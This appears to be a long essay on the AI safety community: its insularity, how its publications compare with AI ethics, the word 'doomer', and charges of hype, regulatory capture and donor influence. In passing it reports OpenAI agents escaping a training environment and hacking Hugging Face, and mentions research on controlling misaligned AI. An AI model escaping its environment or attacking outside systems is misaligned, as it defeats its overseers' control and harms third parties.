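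The AI safety community's best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a website that ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Its job board has pointed readers towards OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. On the community's forums, people post research without peer review and build on one another's work within days. Forecasters estimate when AI will match human abilities, and an earlier date makes the career advice more urgent. Prize competitions offer money for answers to questions the community has chosen.

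Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate the process with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and then realises that the same community now influences journalists and policymakers. Their main claim is that members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, bringing their shared assumptions with them. Funding also helped spread these ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who used FTX grants to take a term off teaching and thought of the money as just another grant.

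*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives examples of these ideas reaching European politics. A speech to the European Parliament included a warning about the risk of extinction, and in 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. Neither example proves that close ties were the cause. Bengio was one of the world's most eminent computer scientists long before he took up AI safety, and Ahmed herself says that ChatGPT's release alarmed people who had been sceptical. The study makes a good case that the network exists, but a weaker case that it changed policy.

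Its most damaging evidence concerns openness about funding and affiliations. When asked whether the community customarily disclosed these, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry must, Ahmed said she and her colleagues had found the opposite, including forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. But she also describes most of the people she has interviewed as very earnest, and says many do not call themselves effective altruists.

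The study also has an insularity problem. It appeared in a special issue whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Earlier reviewers had found some of these papers too negative about the community or too sweeping. The editors took those criticisms as pressure to avoid the subject of power, and they may have been right. Reviewing one another's papers is still awkward when the study criticizes a community that itself bypasses ordinary peer review.

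### The argument about insularity

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, disputes that the community is a closed group. Frazier, who directs a centre for law and AI risk, points out that it has members in many countries and professions, including AI developers who could lose money from strict regulation. He defines membership broadly, though, and counts journalists and biologists who share some of the worries without adopting the label. Many of the people he includes were persuaded by the core group that Ahmed and colleagues describe, so both accounts could be accurate. His evidence that officials in several countries have taken up the community's concerns also supports Ahmed and colleagues' claim about its influence.

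Transformer, a friendlier source that shares its main funder with much of the field, published an article on the field's insularity. It describes a small population in the San Francisco Bay Area and London whose members often work, live and sleep with one another. They risk mistaking agreement among friends for evidence. One group of critics compares research on scheming AI with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which psychologists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods.

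People in the field gave Transformer several defences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that hiring people he already knows saves him from vetting strangers. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and overworked reviewers are passing papers to ChatGPT.

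These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't explain the lack of outside scrutiny afterwards. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues, speed was only one of their reasons. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for outside scrutiny. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also coded the papers alone and gives no comparable count for AI ethics. Still, researchers who warn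 of irreversible disaster have more reason than most to want outsiders to check their results.

Insularity may also be a political disadvantage. A reader who agreed with the Transformer article commented that researchers who speak mainly to each other never learn to explain their work to anyone else. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the related criticism that a technical community focused on extinction raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

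### What the two fields publish

Nobody has studied the ethics community as closely as Ahmed and colleagues studied the safety community, so it is hard to tell whether safety researchers are unusually closed. Published papers allow a rough comparison. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,550 papers published up to July 2025. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers in the proceedings of the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018, excluding talks and workshop proposals. Safety had no equivalent conferences, so they combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780.

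They used software to find distinctive words and topics, and listed the risks and remedies that each field discusses. One of them then read the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. The second round was meant to find safety papers on ethics topics and ethics papers on safety topics.

The ethics papers deal mostly with discrimination and exclusion, and propose fairer algorithms, legal accountability and better design. The safety papers most often deal with badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and unreliable tests, and most commonly propose making models more robust. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in their research, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers study how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs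 of trouble, a method missing from the ethics papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study. The table gives five of them, with the difference in emphasis.

| Shared concern | Emphasis in ethics papers | Emphasis in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Explaining decisions so that people can challenge them | Understanding a model well enough to control it |
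| Unreliable benchmarks | Whether tests capture fairness | Whether tests reveal weak, misused or uncontrollable systems |
| Poor governance | Who is liable for harm | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, and illegal or abusive content | What a model learns and memorises from the data |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether decisions remain fair | Whether performance holds up |

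The language of the two fields has also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers are now written more like the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since they make all scientific prose sound similar.

Some of the contrast comes from how the study selected papers. It sorted them by source, and a conference with "fairness" in its name will naturally supply papers about fairness. It also left out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, and work on "sociotechnical safety", which tries to combine the two approaches. A more serious limit is that an abstract shows what a paper is about but very little about its authors' motives. Two researchers can both write "transparency" in an abstract and still disagree about what counts as evidence.

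AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly co-author papers within their own camp. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The links between the camps depended on very few people and papers. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to 89.7%.

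The two camps were about equally insular. Safety researchers worked with other safety specialists in 73.5% of their collaborations, and ethics researchers with other ethics specialists in 68.2%. If insular co-authorship discredits AI safety, it must count against AI ethics too. But 51% of these authors had a "mixed" record, because Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by keywords and a single term from the other field was enough to qualify. Many researchers evidently touch on both subjects, even if they rarely write with someone from the other camp.

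### Four ways of handling the division

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers deal with these tensions. In *radical confrontation*, they try to discredit the other side. In *disengagement*, they refuse to discuss the disagreement, perhaps by insisting that everyone get on with the technical work. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, they share a conference or a project but keep to separate panels and tasks, which may leave nobody responsible for problems that involve both fairness and control. In *critical bridging*, they state their disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together, for instance by testing the same model for both fairness and control failures.

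The DAIR statement was close to confrontation, though it also contained concrete proposals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can be useful when it exposes hidden assumptions about whose evidence counts, but that its cruder forms drive away newcomers and people with mixed views. They favour bridging the communities through shared research problems, without first trying to reconcile the communities or their philosophies. The overlaps they found show that such problems exist, but it is a guess that working on them would improve relations. They also concede that compromise could sometimes weaken regulation that confrontation would have secured.

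### How much of the division is about substance

Bristow and colleagues arguably identify the main substantive disagreement, which is over how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control. Ethics researchers tend to think this is impossible, or so unlikely in the foreseeable future that it can be ignored. Many of their other disagreements follow from this one, including how urgent the problem is and how far to trust the people who raise it.

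Safety researchers also often want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers put the people who are already worst off first. This difference in values probably matters less than the disagreement about how likely an uncontrollable machine is. Someone who cared only about the worst-off would still fear such a machine if they thought it likely, because it would harm the poor too.

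The two sides also trust different evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studying how AI affects real people was valuable, but technical specialists valued it less and collaborated less often across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the gap may be wider among researchers who never attend such events.

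The two camps disagree much less about remedies. According to Bristow and colleagues, both think that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and both support many of the same policies. The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harm is partly a factual claim about public attention. Competition for grants may also explain some of the hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding and lobbying are among its main causes, but they did not study either.

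The two camps seem to disagree about priorities mostly for substantive reasons, but their refusal to accept each other as legitimate seems mostly social. An ethics researcher who puts the chance of runaway AI near zero and a safety researcher who puts it at one in ten could both want an independent auditor to inspect a model before its release, though they would disagree about what the auditor should look for first.

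## How the word "doomer" works

The word "doomer" is older than the dispute over AI. In the 2000s people on internet forums used it for those who expected oil to run out and society to collapse. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, and the following year the word spread to people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate disaster. By then it suggested someone who had given up, so although it caught on in the AI dispute, it is a strange name for people who campaign for treaties or spend their careers on alignment.

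### One word for several claims

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer. The mildest is that extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Many researchers and several heads of AI companies hold this view. A stronger view is that extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent. The third is that extinction is inevitable and nobody should bother trying to stop it. This view is closest to the older meaning of "doomer", and it is rare among people who worry about AI.

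The estimates behind these views vary widely. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 percent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, gives even odds. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence, but they can still hope that nobody builds one.

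Rob Bensinger has proposed separate names for these positions, though none has caught on. He would call people who put the risk below 2 percent "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2 to 20 percent "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 percent "AGI-alarmed", and anyone higher "AGI-grim". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever people can.

Policy views vary at least as much. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, denied that misalignment was inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", and asked for limited rules while evidence accumulated. By September he wanted a global slowdown. Yudkowsky wants a much longer halt, lasting until people have found ways to make themselves more intelligent. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) found a similar range of views at a picnic about AI risk in a San Francisco park. Skye Gunasekaran,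 who researches AI agents at a software company, thought better cybersecurity would do a lot of good and supported international cooperation to slow the race. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation and legal liability, and compared AI companies to people who manage dangerous animals. Elliot Callender, who had protested outside OpenAI for more than a month, wanted a complete stop.

It is hard to infer which of these policies someone supports from the probability they give. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent might want a ban because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 60 percent might oppose one because they expect less careful developers to ignore it. Gunasekaran said there were plenty of reasons for caution apart from the end of the world.

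When one word covers all these claims, a critic can refute one and dismiss the rest. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the notion of imminent AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". He seems right about the logic, since a dam that will fail in twenty years still needs repair. The dismissal was also premature. As Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models; OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

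More careful critics have the same difficulty. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that delaying AI makes sense only if governments will be more competent later, and he sees no sign that they will. In a LessWrong discussion of the same title, several readers objected that he had the motive wrong, because most people they knew wanted time for technical alignment research, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. Another thought he had greatly overstated how far the policy groups were working towards a pause, and listed more common aims, such as transparency and groundwork for international agreements. His argument is a fair challenge to people who are counting on better government, but the label "doomers" made them look like the whole movement.

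The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* acknowledges a division between ideologues who want a halt and companies such as Anthropic. It calls both groups doomers because, in its view, both think that they and their friends should be in charge of AI. Under that definition, the word no longer depends on how likely a person thinks doom is, so someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could be a doomer.

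### From an opinion to a kind of person

"Hubinger puts the risk above 10 percent" invites the question of how he got that figure. "Hubinger is a doomer" invites questions about Hubinger.

Two sociologists described how this works in other settings. Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that whether an act counts as deviant depends partly on how other people respond to it. If two people smoke the same drug and only one is caught, that person becomes "a drug user", a label that can override everything else about them. In *Stigma* (1963), Erving Goffman observed that people who notice one discrediting trait in someone tend to assume that the person has others.

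Goffman's observation fits some uses of "doomer" well. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Blaze's *The doomer delusion* (2026) compares the movement's whole programme to the firebomb. A reader could easily conclude that a person who assigns a 10 percent chance to extinction probably tolerates arson.

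The concern about violence has a basis. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect had told podcasters before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. But Abrams objects to apocalyptic language, which she also finds among the heads of technology companies. One of her examples is the Senate testimony of Altman, the victim of the attack, so if "doomerism" includes such language, the term applies to him too.

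Amodei takes the label personally. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said in a July 2025 podcast interview that Fortune (2025) covered. He talked about his father, who died in 2006 of an illness that, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, went from 50 percent fatal to 95 percent curable within the next four years. He took the label to mean that he didn't care how soon cures arrived.

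Six months later Amodei was warning other people against "doomerism", which he defines as believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash certain. The blogger Zvi objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this cast Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes and attacked anyone who spoke too plainly. Both could be right. Some warnings probably did go beyond the evidence. It is also convenient for Amodei, whom others call a doomer, to point at someone more extreme, which is boundary work in Gieryn's sense.

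The sociology also fits loosely because some of the people critics call doomers are not outcasts. Becker's subjects included marijuana smokers, whom the police could arrest. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and Amodei runs a leading AI company. Landau-Taylor adds Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, an influential American research institute. In 2023 RAND received $10.5 million for work on AI governance from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist causes.

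The label may still harm less eminent people. Bristow and colleagues record safety researchers' complaints of social and professional punishment for raising concerns in good faith, but don't attribute the punishment to any particular word. Those who use "doomer" as an insult are also powerful. They have included a White House adviser and super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) with backing from Meta and OpenAI. The dispute looks more like a fight between two well-connected groups than a society stigmatizing outsiders.

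Labels of this kind are also easier to shed or acquire than Becker's. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes moving from optimism about AI to extreme concern. He had assumed that automation would keep making people richer, and changed his mind partly because he began to wonder why a state would keep supporting citizens who were no longer economically useful. Someone could share this political worry while thinking extinction very unlikely.

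### How the word spread

Opponents coined the phrase "AI doomers", according to Landau-Taylor. Soon after the pause letter of March 2023, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accused the people behind such warnings of lacking evidence and nuance. Effective accelerationists did much to popularise the phrase. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that it was "basically a group signifier", which identified the speaker as an accelerationist and the target as an enemy.

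Accounts differ on whether anyone accepts the name. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studied the AI safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone there call themselves a doomer. The Blaze claims that adherents proudly reclaim the word. Landau-Taylor says that many find it somewhat offensive, and that some have adopted it for lack of a better one. The clearest examples of people embracing it, or something close to it, are Borretti, who writes a blog, and Shapira, who hosts a podcast called Doom Debates. They are not quite the kind of people Kaplan was studying, and a provocative name is more useful for attracting an audience than for getting a research grant.

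Some journalists have adopted the word more fully than others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* keeps "doomers" in quotation marks and attributes it to the movement's opponents. Singal introduces Yudkowsky as godfather of the "doomer" camp, then drops the quotation marks a few paragraphs later. The MIT Technology Review feature in which Russell appeared opens with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer", then concedes that many of these people would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. The feature is sympathetic to them, so the word needn't be hostile. But a reader who knows it as an insult may not notice that the writer means no harm.

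The word came to cover more things as it spread, much as "safety" had. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* applies "AI doomerism" to Bernie Sanders's warnings about job losses. AISafety.info has found the word used for the belief that AI is doomed to remain weak, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view.

### "Decel", "Luddite", "alarmist" and "cult"

The other insults make different accusations, and some are easier to check.

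"Decel", short for "decelerationist", describes a person's position on policy. It fits Callender and, since September 2026, Amodei. It would also fit a trade unionist who wanted to slow AI down to save jobs, but not a researcher who opposes a pause despite thinking extinction likely.

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and "Luddite" now suggests hostility to technology in general. The word usually describes "doomers" poorly, because many people who fear superintelligence are enthusiastic about almost every other technology. Shapira, for example, calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term. Landau-Taylor notes that some "doomers" use "Luddite" against other opponents of AI.

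An "alarmist" gives warnings out of proportion to the danger, so whether the word is fair depends on how large the danger is. People concerned about extinction have worried about alarmism for years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that if researchers raised too many alarms that later looked unreasonable, people would stop listening. The Dossier says this has already happened with climate change, and that the deadlines for catastrophe passed while the demands for government control remained. One of its examples is the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. McKibben also cited climate change as a precedent, but he drew the opposite lesson, that people had ignored the early warnings.

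"Cult" and "religion" are accusations about why people believe something. Critics from AI ethics have called the fear of extinction pseudo-religious, and some features of the safety community encourage the comparison, such as its members' habit of living and working together. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares predictions of technological doom with Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment. It finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar, though those Christians expected a permanent utopia and today's believers expect destruction. Landau-Taylor also compares Yudkowsky to the Apostles, who refused to name a date for Christ's return while many of their followers expected it in their own lifetimes. Yudkowsky has spoken against predicting when AGI will arrive, but many of his followers do so confidently.

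Both writers concede that none of this bears on whether a particular prediction is true. Palladium also points out that civilisation has survived every technological apocalypse so far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would be left to discuss the record if civilisation had not survived. It is still some reason to ask people who confidently give a date for catastrophe how they arrived at it.

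### Is there a better word?

Defenders of "doomer" can say that it is short and that everyone understands roughly whom it refers to. Landau-Taylor apologises for the rudeness but uses it anyway. He says the people it refers to gave up "AI safety" and then "alignment" after others adopted those names, and that "AI notkilleveryoneism" never caught on. Critics of a movement that lobbies governments need a name for it. The word is also accurate for a few people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts doom in its title, so reviewers can fairly mention doom when they discuss it.

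The proposed replacements also have problems. "AI pessimist" would include Timnit Gebru, who harshly criticizes both AI and the fear that it will cause extinction. In *What's in a name?*, an online discussion of the problem, one commenter who worries about superintelligence says he could pass for an "AI optimist" because he thinks a treaty to prevent it is quite achievable. The term could also describe someone who expects AI to replace humanity and welcomes that. The commenter is also unimpressed by "AI prepper".

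The case against "doomer" is partly that it is imprecise and partly that it may do damage. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) treats "doomer" and "accelerationist" as signs that online debate has become tribal. Bristow and colleagues draw on research about political conflict to argue that when people sort themselves into two fixed groups, stereotyping becomes easier and there are fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea carries weight because their own side usually opposes it. An accelerationist who endorsed a safety rule would be one, but fewer accelerationists might do so if it meant being called a doomer.

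This is plausible for AI, but no experiment seems to have measured whether the word "doomer" reduces anyone's credibility. Researchers could easily test this by showing readers the same warning, attributing it to "an AI doomer" for half of them and "an AI safety researcher" for the rest, and comparing how far each group believes it. The word might seriously damage a speaker's credibility, or readers might ignore it and judge the speaker by credentials such as a Nobel Prize.

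Careful writers are probably better off describing a person's views than using the word "doomer." "A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent and wants mandatory testing" is clumsy, but it lets readers see which claims they might dispute.

### Labels for the other side

Unlike "doomer," "accelerationist" is a label some people chose: effective accelerationists invented their own name and are generally happy to use it. Kaplan describes an extreme version of their view, in which AI should go ahead even if it wipes out humanity, because intelligence would still advance in the universe. The label becomes unfair when safety advocates apply it to anyone who opposes a particular regulation, such as an engineer who just thinks the rule would be useless.

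The name also describes what people want, which may differ from what they bring about. Salon (2024) and Landau-Taylor, whose politics have little in common, argue that the people who warned about superintelligence did more to speed it up than the accelerationists have. One of their examples is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century and invested early in DeepMind.

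"Booster" is a label people nearly always apply to others, not themselves. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides the debate into Boosters, Doomers and Realists, and counts both Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun as Boosters. Both men fear over-regulation more than under-regulation, but Andreessen wants AI built as fast as possible, while LeCun thinks the fears about AI are mistaken. Gebru is listed as a Realist, a name that flatters her side, since the dispute is about what is real. Prospect doubts that boosters and doomers differ much, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. The two groups may talk about AI in similar ways, but they want opposite things done about it.

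The harshest label for critics of AI safety is "denier", which echoes climate denial. Like "doomer", it merges separate claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people use about AI risk, found five speakers who thought other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, were more credible than an AI takeover. Two others thought any probability of doom was mere speculation, and two thought the danger was too distant to act on. The first five take catastrophic risk seriously and disagree only about which catastrophes to worry about.

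"Denier" also implies that the evidence has settled the question. That is reasonable for global warming, which scientists have measured for decades. Nobody has comparable measurements of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and the Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may be badly wrong, but they are not denying a measurement. The word would be fairer for someone who insisted, after the break-in at Hugging Face, that AI agents never escape from their tests.

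## Accusations about motive: hype, regulatory capture and paid alarm

Many critics focus more on who gains from warnings about AI than on whether the warnings are true. Some think the warnings advertise AI companies' products. Others think the largest companies want rules that smaller rivals can't meet, and others think a few rich donors have paid for the alarm. The Daily Wire made all three accusations in one article in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about extinction. It also said that people should take the concerns seriously even if the motives behind them were bad. The three accusations depend on different premises, and evidence for one is sometimes evidence against another.

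### Warnings as advertising

The hype argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that could wipe out humanity would have to be extraordinarily powerful.
2. Customers, investors and governments want powerful machines, and they defer to the people who can build them.
3. AI companies therefore gain when people hear that AI might wipe out humanity.
4. So the warnings are a kind of advertising, and the public should discount them.

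The science writer Philip Ball gives a subtler version in Prospect. He thinks the industry has exploited old stories about rebellious machines, from *Frankenstein* onwards, to promote a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. According to the myth, AI is so dangerous because their special genius produced it. Ball thinks the myth has worked so well that these men now seem to believe it themselves, and he doesn't accuse them of lying.

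Emily Bender, one of the four researchers who answered the pause letter in 2023, is more concerned with who counts as an expert. She complains that insiders get a credulous hearing, whether they promise wonders or predict extinction, while journalists ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Neither version requires anyone to have planned the warnings as marketing, which makes both more plausible than the crude charge but also harder to test.

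Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, rejects the third step. He grants that talk of extinction might make a product sound too powerful to do without, but writes that "if it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." When Anthropic researchers spoke out in September, politicians called for hearings and pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to list their shares and needed rapid growth to justify their valuations.

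Some of Amodei's opponents also think his warnings hurt AI companies. Fortune (2026) covered a dispute that August in which a critic named Baker, whom Amodei counts among Silicon Valley's libertarians, blamed him for fuelling the public's dislike of AI. Baker worried that this dislike was making business difficult for AI companies. He wanted Amodei to present AI more positively, which would be strange advice if the warnings were bringing in customers.

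Lost business doesn't prove that nobody meant the warnings as marketing, because marketing can fail. Kantrowitz's reply is also weaker for 2023, when Altman signed the statement on extinction risk and a pause was less likely. A warning that frightens voters might also impress investors.

Many of the people who gave the warnings had nothing to sell, which is the bigger problem for the hype argument. Norbert Wiener warned about machines with badly chosen goals in 1960, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers more freely. Hype might explain why companies repeat or tolerate the warnings, but it doesn't explain where the warnings came from.

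None of this refutes Ball's complaint about credulity, which Kantrowitz partly shares. Kantrowitz calls the researchers' estimates guesswork and says that putting a percentage on them only makes them look mathematical. He and Ball agree more about the quality of the evidence than about who profits from it.

### Rules that only large companies can meet

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest firms, bends regulation to serve its own interests. The accusation against AI safety starts from the fact that many costs of obeying a rule are the same for every company, whatever its size. If every developer had to produce a safety report that cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $10 billion could easily afford it, while a start-up with $6 million in the bank might close. The large company could therefore gain by calling for the requirement, and frightening the public would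 be one way to get it passed.

In October 2025, David Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rejected the charge and presented his aims as consistent with Vice President JD Vance's, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Amodei's side (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought it was convenient for accelerationists to dismiss safety as one company's commercial tactic.

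The accusation of regulatory capture is easier to test than the one about hype, because companies take positions on bills. A company trying to capture its regulators would be expected to support rules that burden small rivals more heavily, and to oppose both exemptions for those rivals and rules that apply mainly to itself.

Anthropic's record doesn't fit this accusation well. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) says the company supports the efforts of states such as California and New York, which have passed stricter AI laws. California's law, SB 53, requires transparency from large AI companies, including Anthropic, and protects their whistleblowers. A law aimed at large companies is a poor way to hurt start-ups. Sacks could answer that the harm comes from dozens of states passing different laws, and a small company would struggle to follow them all. That is an argument against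 a patchwork of laws, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wants one to hurt its rivals.

OpenAI's conduct over SB 53 looks somewhat more like capture. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that campaigned for the bill, says OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking that any company doing evaluation work with the federal government be excused from all the bill's requirements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had not opposed the bill and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. He also said OpenAI was one of the few labs that let the American and British governments test its models. These statements all appear in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, which is fiercely critical of the company. If Calvin describes the letter correctly, OpenAI was asking for an exemption that it was unusually well placed to use.

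The large companies also disagree about regulation, whereas a simple theory of capture would predict that they all support strict rules because those rules protect them. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI. In New York, a campaign group with money from OpenAI's president spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI safety law, and a group backed by Anthropic spent even more to elect him.

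Capture can also produce weak rules. Gizmodo, which calls regulatory capture in AI a real concern, reports that technology companies lobbied state legislatures in the early 2020s for industry-approved privacy laws. A single, undemanding federal standard could serve AI companies the same way. A licensing scheme that required new companies to get official permission before training a large model would be a better test of Sacks's theory. The charge would be much stronger if Anthropic designed a scheme that it could easily satisfy and newcomers could not.

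### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks made a different accusation, that a small circle of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI by spending $1 billion on what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She says the result is a top-down movement, not a grassroots one.

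The sum is roughly right. Weiss-Blatt explained in a post on X, reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that two summaries of public data had reached $500 million and $883 million. Neither included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, which would raise them to about $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion. This addition needs some care because an institute may not have spent all the money it has received.

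The donors' own figures give a similar total without it. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* adds $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. Together, that is about $850 million from one foundation, although the two sources may not count exactly the same grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists roughly another $150 million from other funders in 2025 alone, with some double counting.

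Sacks's figure is out of date, because Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin's estimates for all funders that year add up to nearly $1.8 billion, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report, which puts spending by "doomers" around Coefficient at $5.9 billion so far. This much larger figure is harder to believe, because it probably includes a great deal of money that had nothing to do with AI. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives Coefficient's total giving to all causes since 2014 as about $7 billion, and half of its planned giving for 2026 goes to global health charities.

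### What the donors paid for

Most of the recent grants pay for research. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Some of this money goes on computing power and salaries high enough to compete for talented staff. According to Campos and Schiff, earlier grants paid for student training, conferences, fellowships and academic research.

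Redwood's work is hard to describe as propaganda. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models.

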